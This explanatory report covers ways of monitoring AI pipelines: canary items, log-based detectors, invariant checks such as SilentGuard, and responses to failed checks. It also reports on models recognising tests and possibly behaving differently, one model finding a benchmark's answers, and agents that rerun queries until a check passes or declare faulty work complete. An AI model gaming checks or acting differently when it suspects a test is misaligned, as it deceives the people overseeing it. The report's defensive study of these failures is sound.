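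Ye and Lin built a detector that uses only the log. One rule flags a correct answer if the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags it if the agent navigated the datasheet but never searched the text or extracted a table, which a second look would require. To test the rules, they planted 50 faults, two for each claim. They removed Claude's navigation tools in one run and its search and table tools in the other, and inserted a correct value both times. The detector caught all 50 faults, while the answer check caught none.

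Ye and Lin stress that the perfect score was guaranteed, because they had removed exactly the tools that the rules check for. The detector's lack of false alarms in 207 ordinary runs with correct answers is more informative. But those runs cover only 25 claims, so up to about 11% of claims could still cause false alarms.

The detector failed a harder test, in which the researchers left all the tools working but corrupted their output. They did 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1. In half of the runs the tools returned nothing, and in the other half they returned text from a motor driver's datasheet. The agent usually declined to answer, but in eight runs it gave a wrong value. Six of those values came from the motor driver's datasheet, including a row that Claude copied word for word as the light sensor's operating temperature. The detector could not flag any of the eight, because the agent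 had opened and searched a document. The test's answer key would have caught these errors, but there is no answer key for a real datasheet.

Searching the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation works better. In the decoy runs, the agent recorded 11 quotations, and none of them appears in that datasheet. The search also needs its own test. In three audited runs of Infineon's live service, a similar check failed to find 17 of 84 extracted values in their source and raised no alarm, because it was programmed to report only errors in the search itself.

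The invoice company can likewise record which file each step opened and check that the quoted total appears in the original invoice. This would catch an answer taken from the wrong invoice, but it would miss the decimal-comma fault if the pipeline quoted "1.234,50" correctly and then converted it to 1.23.

### When a model recognises the test

Workers who recognise gold questions can try hard on those and less on the rest. Whether AI models do something similar depends on how well they can tell a test from real use and whether doing so changes their answers.

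Models can tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models sorted 746 records of chats and agents' work into tests and real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies did best within its family. Smaller models do worse. Among the 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

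Much of this skill is noticing the format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts in which both tests and real requests could look like exam questions or casual messages. On this set, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and two models that had done well before scored at chance because they classified nearly everything in exam format as a test. An invoice canary in the same format as the real invoices contains few such clues.

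Models rarely mention unprompted that they might be in a test. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched the written reasoning of two models during a test of tool use. One never referred to a test, benchmark or experiment in 35,095 pieces of reasoning, and the other did so in 37 of 44,240. Models may still detect tests without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each.

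The clearest changes in behaviour concern safety. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four models, in six languages, that a conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.9 points more of the harmless ones. These results measure only refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether a model reads an invoice more carefully when it suspects a test.

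The closest evidence on ordinary factual items comes from one small model, GPT-OSS-20B. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave it arithmetic problems with exact answers, worded either like an exam or like a casual request. Exam wording raised accuracy by 2 points at medium reasoning effort and by 12 points at high effort. With 50 runs in each group, even the larger difference may be due to chance. The exam version also asked for step-by-step work, while the casual one asked for the answer alone, so the difference may have nothing to do with recognising a test. With exam instructions in Urdu, accuracy rose by 8 points at medium effort and fell by 12.5 points at high effort.

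There is no good evidence yet that models do better on plain factual items because they recognise a test. Agents with web access are a greater worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model identified the research benchmark it was working on and obtained the answers. The effect on the score was small. When Anthropic improved its detection for a multi-agent version of the test, it flagged 11 unintended solutions. After it removed the leaks, the agents still solved eight of those problems.

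An operator can check whether canaries stand out by asking a model to separate them from real invoices in a mixed set. Asking in several ways helps, because Li and colleagues found that a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another. They also found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. If one model writes all the canaries, its style may make them recognizable.

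A model can also recognise canaries from their surroundings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses records of real coding work to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. The invoice company could do this by sending a real invoice through the canaries' upload route and a canary through the ordinary one. Neither method rules out a model that recognises the canaries and hides the fact. Li and colleagues assume that models answer such questions honestly, and acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

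### Wrong answer keys

Most mistakes in an answer key cause false alarms, and whoever investigates the alarm will usually correct the key. A mistake is more dangerous when the pipeline makes it too, because the canary then passes every time. This is likely if the model used in the pipeline also wrote the key, or if someone responds to a failed canary by storing the pipeline's latest output as the expected answer. It can also happen when a correct key goes out of date. Suppose the pipeline calculates sales tax, and a country raises its rate. If nobody updates either the pipeline or the key, the canary will keep passing while every new invoice from that country gets the old rate.

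In the Infineon study, three of the five expected values for the current sensor were wrong at first. For example, the answer key gave the maximum supply current as 7.5 milliamps, a start-up current from a different row, instead of 6. The researchers found these mistakes because the models' answers disagreed with the key. They point out that a mistake would have gone unnoticed if the models had made it too.

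A better check is to have a second person work out the answers without seeing the key or any output. When someone did this for all 25 claims, their answers matched the key on 21, differed on two, and were blank on two. One difference was the same pressure in another unit, and the other was the second person's mistake. One of the blanks exposed a defect in the claim, which stated a supply voltage of 3.0 volts when the datasheet specified that property at 1.8 volts. The method takes time, and two people can misread an ambiguous table in the same way.

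Ye and Lin also tested whether their scoring was too lenient by comparing each claim's key with the output for a different claim. These pairs should all fail, but 17 of 600 passed for GPT-5.1 and 13 of 600 for Claude, mostly where the key was a very short string. An operator can run the same test on a set of canaries in seconds.

### Faults between checks and between items

A canary tests the pipeline at one moment, so a few canaries can easily all land in stretches where it is working well. Laban and colleagues found that models usually damage documents in sudden large losses rather than gradually. The models got through some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These losses explained about 80% of all the damage. GPT 5.4 had one within the first two edits in 14% of its runs, and within the first 20 in 55%.

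Other faults appear only when the pipeline combines items. Suppose a model adds up each supplier's invoices but skips some when a supplier has more than 50. The suppliers in the six canaries have only one or two invoices each, so all six canaries pass, while the totals for the largest real suppliers are too low. The experiments with documents suggest that combining is a weak point. GPT 5.2 found edits that restructured a whole document, for instance by splitting and merging it or classifying its parts, significantly harder than local edits.

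The company could invent a supplier with 60 invoices, scatter them through the batch and check the total. Ranking is harder to test. If the report lists the ten largest suppliers, a canary supplier owed 620 euros will be too small to appear, and one large enough to appear will push a real supplier off the list. Invented suppliers also can't be used to test whether the pipeline mixes up two real ones. To test that, the company needs a copy of the batch in which it can alter real suppliers' invoices without affecting any payment.

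### Canaries that change the work

Planted material can itself cause errors, for example by taking up space in a model's context. In the document experiments, each model normally received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant files along with the document it had to edit. Without these files, GPT 5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. After two edits the difference was only 0.4 points, so a short trial would have missed most of the harm. A one-page canary is much smaller than those files and should do no harm in a pipeline that handles each invoice separately, but the risk grows when one prompt contains many documents.

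A canary can also change a figure that the pipeline uses to make decisions. Suppose the 2,000 real invoices average 500 euros, and the pipeline sends any invoice above ten times the batch average to a person for review. Adding one canary for a million euros raises the average to almost 1,000 and the threshold from 5,000 to almost 10,000. A real invoice for 8,000 euros is then not reviewed. Removing the canary before the pipeline writes its report doesn't undo the missed review.

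A canary can also remain in the text after its row is removed from a table. A model that writes a commentary might mention the invented supplier as a new business partner. Code can search for the supplier's name, but that search would miss a sentence such as "one new supplier accounted for much of the increase".

The safest course is to remove the canaries before any step that combines items, but then they no longer test those steps. The company can instead run the combining steps twice, once with the canaries and once without, and use only the result from the run without them. This takes more computation, and if a language model does the combining, the two runs may differ by chance.

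### Tuning until the canaries pass

When a canary fails, developers change the pipeline until it passes, but the change may fix only that canary and not the cause of the error. For example, someone could add an instruction that amounts from one supplier use a decimal comma and leave invoices from other German suppliers wrong.

Repeated attempts also make it likely that some run will pass every canary by luck. A pipeline in which each canary fails 5% of the time passes 20 independent canaries in 36% of runs. If developers independently test five versions of a prompt, all with that same 5% failure rate, the chance that at least one passes every canary is 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89%. Releasing that version would leave the error rate at 5%.

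Tuning can still reflect a problem after the problem is fixed. Ye and Lin reran all their experiments after finding that the instructions contained the answers. But they had chosen the claims, the pass marks and the strings that a correct answer must contain while the leak existed. They concede that leaked runs may have influenced those choices, which rerunning the models could not undo.

The usual safeguard against tuning a pipeline to its canaries is a reserve set that developers never see and that the operator runs only when a version is ready for release. Each failure the operator reports reveals something about the reserve set, so it gradually becomes an ordinary training set and needs replacing. Only the failure rate on canaries that nobody has used for tuning is a useful guide to how the pipeline performs on real work.

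### Round-trip tests on real documents

Round-trip tests avoid several of these problems because they can check the real items without an answer key. In Laban and colleagues' round-trip tests, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average after 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models was half. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones mostly altered it, which a reader is less likely to notice. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

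The comparison needs as much care as the edits. Changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms doesn't alter a recipe, but changing it to 800 grams would ruin it. The researchers therefore wrote a separate comparison program for each of the 52 fields. General measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these programs' scores.

A round-trip check works only for steps that can be reversed. The invoice company could split a batch by supplier, merge it again and check that all 2,000 invoices are still there with the same amounts. It could not detect an inverted exchange rate this way, because dividing dollars by 0.90 and then multiplying by 0.90 returns the original amount. A model that does nothing would pass too, so the operator also has to check the intermediate result. Laban and colleagues warn that a model trained on such tests could learn to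 pass them this way.

### Second readings and votes

Another way to check real items is to have two or more systems read each invoice and compare the results. Suppose three systems each get 5% of amounts wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same invoice only 0.7% of the time, and even then they will seldom give the same wrong amount. A majority vote would remove almost all the errors. But if all three misread the continental format, used on 1% of the invoices, they will agree on a wrong amount for each of those invoices, and the vote will accept it.

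AI systems do share errors, such as the security holes that several coding frameworks left when running the same model. Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the Infineon study, two models were asked for the bit depth of the light sensor's converter, and both gave the range of its output instead. They passed only because the quotation they attached contained the right number. One shared error in a small study can't show how common such errors are.

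Ordinary code provides a more independent check on arithmetic than another language model does. It can add up the extracted amounts and compare the totals with those in the report, and it won't share a language model's tendency to skip rows. But if an amount was misread during extraction, the code will add it up without flagging the error.

The most independent check relies on evidence from outside the documents. Ye and Lin put the sensors in a test chamber to test the datasheets' claims, but they could confirm only two of 37, including 12 from a fourth component in the total. Both checks were weak; one tested only whether the measured air pressure lay within the barometer's stated range. In another experiment, they kept the real pressure reading and gradually altered the limit in the datasheet until it excluded that reading. The extraction check passed every time because the agent copied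 the altered limit accurately, while the physical check went from pass to inconclusive to fail. A company's purchase orders and delivery records, where they exist, could provide similar outside evidence for checking invoices.

### Tracing claims to their sources

For written reports, an operator can trace each statement back through the steps that produced it. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* automates this by linking each text in a pipeline's run to the texts that a model used to write it. A language model splits the final report into separate claims. For each claim, it selects sentences from the texts one step back that support or contradict it, then judges whether the claim is supported. If it is, VeriTrail moves back another step, checking only the inputs of the texts those sentences came from, until it reaches the original sources. After a set number of unfavourable verdicts in a row, it stops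 and reports the step where the error probably arose.

In Microsoft's example, a final answer stated that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. One earlier text linked battery problems to weak sales, and another linked battery problems to the Chinese car market, but none linked all three. VeriTrail traced the error to the last step, which had combined the two claims. Canary facts probably wouldn't reveal a mistake like this because it depends on what is in the real documents.

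VeriTrail's code numbers every sentence and discards any number the model makes up, so the quoted evidence is always real, but the verdict still depends on the model's judgment. Microsoft tested VeriTrail on summaries of novels and on questions about news articles, with over 100,000 tokens of source material. It detected unsupported claims better than the usual methods with every model tried except one, where it did better on one measure of accuracy but not on another. Microsoft uses it only for research.

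VeriTrail starts from the claims in the report, so it can't detect anything the report leaves out. It also doesn't check the sources themselves, so a correct sum of truncated data would pass.

### Which checks can reveal which errors

The table compares canary facts with these methods and with a random audit. Most entries are inferences from how each check works, since few studies have compared the checks directly.

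| Error | Canary facts | Log of steps | Round trip | Second reading or vote | Tracing to sources | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every amount in one format misread | Yes, if a canary has that format | No | No | Only if the readers don't share the fault | Sometimes | Yes, if the format is common |
| Occasional misread digit | Rarely | No | No | Usually | Sometimes | Estimates the rate but misses most cases |
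| Answer given without opening the document | Yes, if the value is invented and hasn't leaked | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes, if it looks for the quotation | Only if the answer is wrong |
| Wrong document read | Only if it happens to a canary | Only if the log identifies the file | No | Yes, if the second reader has the right file | Yes, if it searches the right file | Yes |
| Invoice lost in joining or summing | Only if the canaries are combined in the same way | No | Yes, for splitting and merging | Yes, if code recalculates the total | No | Only if the auditor checks totals |
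| Exchange rate inverted | Yes | No | No | Yes, with a separate source for the rate | Sometimes | Yes |
| Unsupported statement in the report | Rarely | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the audit covers the text |
| Better work on recognised canaries than on real items | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Wrong amount on the supplier's own invoice | No | No | No | Only with outside records | No | Only with outside records |

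## What should happen when a check fails?

Detecting an error prevents harm only if a person or a program acts on it. The mildest response to a failed check is to record it and carry on, and the most drastic is to discard all the work since the last check that passed.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the failure | A canary that sometimes fails in a healthy pipeline | Nobody reads the log |
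| Warn the model | The agent has another way to get the answer | The model uses the bad result anyway |
| Rerun the step | Brief faults, such as a timeout | The same wrong answer, or a second payment |
| Withhold the result | A reliable check has failed on that very result | The user gets no answer |
| Stop the pipeline | The next step is hard to undo | Correct work is late too |
| Discard everything since the last passed check | Nobody can tell which items the fault affected | Correct work is lost, and the fault may be older |

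Logging a failed check is a weak response on its own. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, one component couldn't find a file it needed, switched to an unfiltered mode and recorded the switch in its log. Nobody read the entry, and the component ran unfiltered for five days.

Discarding everything since the last passed check works only if a pass reliably shows that the fault was absent. The decimal-comma fault makes the "1.234,50" canary fail every time, so a pass at 10:00 and a failure at 11:00 show that the fault began between them. But if a fault makes a canary fail only 5% of the time, the canary will pass 19 times on average before its first failure, so the fault probably began well before the last pass.

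### From a failed canary to the invoices to redo

Suppose the extraction step reads the "1.234,50" canary as 1.23. Code holds back the finance report, much as an encryption module stops its output in the error state. The operator first confirms that the check is right by comparing the canary document with the answer key. They then run the canary twice more and keep the original result. If both reruns return 1.23, the fault is persistent. If a rerun returns 1,234.50, the original failure still counts, because the pipeline processed the real invoices under the same conditions as the first run.

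Next, the operator varies the amount to find out which amounts trigger the fault. "950,00" and the Irish "1,234.50" come back correctly, but "1.000,00" comes back as 1.00, so amounts of a thousand or more in the continental format are suspect.

The company has to search the original documents to find the real invoices at risk, because an extracted total of 1.23 looks like any other small amount. Suppose a search of the scanned text for amounts in this format finds 160 invoices. It may miss blurred ones. The fault divides amounts by a thousand, so any affected total below a million euros comes out at 1,000 or less. Staff can therefore look for missed invoices by comparing the remaining small totals from continental suppliers with the scans, and skip the large totals.

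The operator also needs to know when the fault began. If the same canary passed yesterday, yesterday's batch is probably safe. If the company added the canary only this morning, earlier passes by other canaries don't help. The company then has to search old batches back to the last time the extraction step was known to read such amounts correctly, and it may already have paid some of those invoices.

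Entering the 160 invoices by hand takes eight hours at three minutes each, compared with 100 hours for all 2,000. The company then recalculates the affected suppliers' totals and releases the report. The hand-entered amounts also give the developers 160 real invoices with known answers for testing the repair.

This works because the fault has a visible trigger. If a canary for 310.00 euros comes back once as 340.00 and never again, the company has no trigger to search for. It can instead have a second system read the whole batch, or audit a random sample to see whether the error rate has risen.

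When a person finds an error that the canaries missed, the company should add a canary for it. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

### Testing a real result with an invariant

An invariant can test a real result directly. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a system that does this for agents that get their data from APIs. SilentGuard is part of the harness, the ordinary code that runs an agent's tool calls.

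Suppose a catalogue lists 100 tumour samples, of which 30 passed quality control. An agent asks how many passed but gets the name of the quality filter slightly wrong. The API ignores the filter and returns 100. The reply has the normal format and contains no sign of the error.

SilentGuard then sends two queries of its own, one for tumour samples that did not pass and one for all tumour samples. The first two counts should add up to the third:

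*N*(tumour and passed) + *N*(tumour and not passed) = *N*(tumour)

If the API works, the two queries return 30 and 70, which add up to the expected 100. If it ignores the quality filter in both queries, each returns 100 and they add up to 200. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the question, at two extra queries each, so three conditions take six.

Software testers call this kind of invariant a metamorphic relation, because it links the outputs for several related inputs. The test that adds 10 euros to a real invoice also relies on one.

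Unless data is missing, a broken count identity means that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. If the API ignores the word "not", it returns 30 for both the query and its negation. The sum is then 60 instead of 100, even though the agent's answer of 30 was right. Missing data can also cause a false alarm, because if ten of the 100 samples have no quality status, a correct API may return 30 and 60.

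The identity also misses errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose the API matches only the beginning of a word, so that a search for "pass" also counts 15 samples marked "pass-with-warnings". It returns 45 and 55, which add up to 100, so the error goes undetected.

### Silent failures in 11 of 15 public APIs

The researchers also measured how often real APIs fail this way. They sent 15 public research APIs a query with no filter, a query with the documented filter, and queries with two or three plausible misspellings or wrong names for that filter. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count as a success. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225.

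The researchers could also test 14 of the 15 APIs for missing records, and six of these returned fewer records than requested without any warning. Three APIs silently ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. These probes show that the APIs can fail silently, but they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in normal use.

### Warning the model or withholding the number

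The main experiment used 36 counting questions about a catalogue of 400 invented records. The researchers built six faults into the catalogue's API, and each fault repeated on every call. Seven open models answered every question twice under each fault and twice with no fault. The table gives average percentages.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
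|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warn the model | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Recalculate the count automatically | 3.0 | 57.3 | 39.7 | 83.3 |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

The warning made little difference, although the models' responses reflected it. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the models still reported the number. Allowing them to answer that the count could not be determined helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, the share did not exceed 4% for any model.

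Permission without a check barely helped, with 73.3% of answers wrong. The researchers used another model as a judge to test the effects of evidence and enforcement separately. When the judge had the results of the extra queries but could only advise, 71.2% of answers were wrong. When the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected, but the judge did not have those results, 70.8% were wrong. When the judge had the results and the harness blocked whatever it rejected, 6.1% were wrong.

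Hiding the failed number, as SilentGuard does, also matters. In a version that left the number visible but accepted only counts that passed the check, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept sending different queries until one passed, then reported its count, which answered a different question.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulted runs with no guard and 0.5% with SilentGuard. A plain warning cut the wrong-answer rate of one model, Sol, from 89.4% to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong. But the models then answered just 20.4% of the fault-free questions correctly, down from 92.1%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

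### The price of withholding

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer, and it does less well on faults it was not designed for. After finalizing the method, the researchers wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 cases without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. The count identity held in all 53 cases that still produced wrong answers.

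Automatic recalculation recovered the right count in more than half of the faulted runs, which makes it look much better in the table. But on the new faults it gave 102 wrong answers and marked 49 of them as verified, so a user could not have told those 49 from correct answers.

Whether to withhold an answer depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, withholding is better than having no guard when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.2 points. Withholding is better than automatic recalculation when the penalty exceeds 43.6 points for the original faults, but only 0.8 points for the new ones. Automatic recalculation is therefore attractive only when the operator already knows which fault has occurred.

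An agent can recover from a failed check when the harness specifies what to change. In another experiment, agents used nine of the real APIs with documentation in which one filter name was wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from a simpler check, which rejects any filter name missing from the API's published list. Used alone, that check left 21.0% of answers wrong.

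### Reruns, warnings and second chances

SilentGuard repeats a failed call once before it withholds anything. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks that need several tools, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks when the fault affected only the first call, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It barely helped when the fault persisted. Sending every call twice also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, so a pipeline should rerun only steps that are safe to repeat.

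Warnings can work if they list other tools the agent could use. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached a warning to tool results, such as a negative price, that broke rules learned from normal runs. The agents could ignore the warning. Across four models, the share of ToolMaze tasks completed despite a fault rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a further test, a warning that did not list other tools was no better than no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points.

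The same method left 72.2% of answers wrong in the SilentGuard experiment. Its rules flagged only 3.5% of the faulted runs, because a wrong count usually looks like a normal number.

A middle option is to reject an answer once and let the agent revise it. Kaynar and colleagues did this with their supervising model, and the share of runs that reached the correct answer rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. In an early version, the supervisor itself judged whether an answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version relies mostly on code, and a run can still succeed after a mistaken rejection because the agent can resubmit its answer.

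A pipeline can also enforce a check when an agent tries to declare its work finished. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models design mechanical parts by writing code, and gave them measurements of the resulting shapes. One rule prevented the agent from finishing until it had received the measurements for its final code. With this rule, 5 of 156 attempts ended with a faulty part that the agent reported as complete, compared with 14 when the agent got the same kind of feedback without the rule.

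Blocking is most valuable just before an action that is hard to undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes code that checks each change an airline's customer-service agent attempts and rejects those that break the airline's policy. The small model GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of its tasks with these checks and 29.6% without them, because it could try something else after a rejection. An invoice company could put a similar check before each payment.

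### How far this applies to canaries

The SilentGuard experiments contain no planted items, so applying their findings to canaries is an inference. SilentGuard withholds the result involved in the failed test. When a canary fails, the wrong result is one nobody was going to use. The failure is only evidence that the results for real items may also be wrong, and how strong that evidence is depends on the fault.

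The results for the 160 invoices in the continental format are almost certainly wrong, so withholding them is as well justified as withholding a count that broke the identity. If the failure instead points to a fault that spoils 5% of all invoices at random, withholding the batch would block 1,900 correct results to stop 100 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a wrong result does more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. The case for withholding is weaker still if the failure may be a false alarm.

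Withholding output does much less harm if it is temporary. Most suppliers will not notice if the company pays them a day late, so it can hold the whole batch while someone investigates. An agent answering a customer on the phone can't wait that long.

Invariants can help show which invoices in a suspect batch are wrong. If the pipeline also extracts the net amount and the tax, the two should add up to the total. An invoice for 1.037,39 net and 197,11 tax has a total of 1.234,50. The faulty step reads these as 1.04, 197.11 and 1.23, which do not add up. But it reads 10.000,00, 1.900,00 and 11.900,00 as 10.00, 1.90 and 11.90, which do. The larger invoice passes because all its amounts are wrong by the same factor, so passing this test does not show that an invoice was read correctly.

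The finding about warnings probably carries over more directly. After a canary fails, code should hold the report, because a model told to be careful may well write it anyway. A warning would also reveal to the model which item was planted. Alerts left in a model's context can also cause harm. In one of Wu's incidents, the system stored an alert in a user's chat history. When the user asked about something unrelated 36 minutes later, the model mistook the alert for a task and told the user to change the computer's security settings.

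### Keeping alarms worth reading

Staff who get too many alarms start to ignore them, and the usual remedy for this alarm fatigue is to raise fewer, better alarms. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared warning the agent at every step with warning it only when a result broke a rule. Warning only about broken rules reduced the number of warnings per model from about 600 to between 80 and 91. They detected no drop in completed tasks, although their test could have missed a moderate one.

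Even rare false alarms can do damage. One study compared 114 pairs of fault-free runs, one run in each pair with a monitor and one without. The monitor issued 16 false warnings. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor, and five succeeded only without it.

SilentGuard responds more strongly when a check is more reliable. For a rule learned from examples, it estimates the false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of normal results that have obeyed the rule. It withholds a result only if this rate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 normal results. Otherwise it issues a warning. An operator could similarly let a new canary raise an alert but not stop the pipeline until it has passed on many healthy runs. It would be reasonable to let even a new canary stop the pipeline if the result exactly matches a known fault, such as 1.23.

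The alarm also has to be informative. One of Wu's scheduled jobs failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The job had actually failed because a backup model provider's free quota had run out, but three layers of software had removed this information. A canary alarm should give the expected and actual values, the step where they first differed, the model version and the kinds of real invoices at risk. If an outdated exchange rate makes two canaries fail, staff should get one alarm that lists both.

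### When the check itself breaks

The program that checks the canaries can crash, lose its answer key or fail to reach a server. A check fails open if work continues when this happens, and it fails closed if work stops.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps an AI agent running for weeks. Before the agent handles certain inputs, the system uses random strings (canary tokens, not canary facts) to test whether those inputs can take control of the model or make it leak information. If the model running the test returns an error, the system treats the test as inconclusive and continues. After three consecutive errors, it alerts the operator.

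This rule is defensible because model services often fail for ordinary reasons. Brady's system recorded 714 timeouts in 23 days, and stopping for each failed test could have made the agent unusable. But a test that repeatedly fails twice and then works once will never trigger the alert, even though two-thirds of the inputs go untested. Counting the errors in the last hour or day would catch this pattern.

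The same system also shows the danger of the opposite choice. On April 5, 2026, a bug made a separate check on the agent's output so strict that it rejected every reply, including single-word acknowledgements. The agent finished its work but could not deliver any of it until Brady fixed the bug.

A check that passes everything is harder to notice than one that blocks everything. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months because the program looked for their code in the wrong field and ran an empty string instead. In another case, an automated edit introduced the same bug into eight jobs. A fail-open safeguard caught the resulting errors and skipped the new validation step in all eight, so every test still passed.

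Wu discovered the 67 empty checks after deliberately breaking something a new check should have caught and getting no alarm. Operators should therefore repeat this test with a corrupted canary on a schedule, such as weekly. The checking program should also report how many canaries it compared, so that "0 failures out of 0" does not look like a clean run.

The alarm must not depend on the system it monitors. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter blocked even the emergency channel, another monitor only wrote to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking. A separate timer is safer. It alerts a person through another channel if, by six o'clock, it has not received a message confirming that the program has compared all seven canary invoices.

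Whether to stop or continue then depends on the next step. The invoice company should fail closed before payments, since a short delay does less harm than sending money based on unchecked amounts. It can fail open for an internal summary if the summary includes a note that nobody has checked the canaries. If a payment is due that day and the check is still broken, a named person can compare the largest invoices with the scans and release them for payment.
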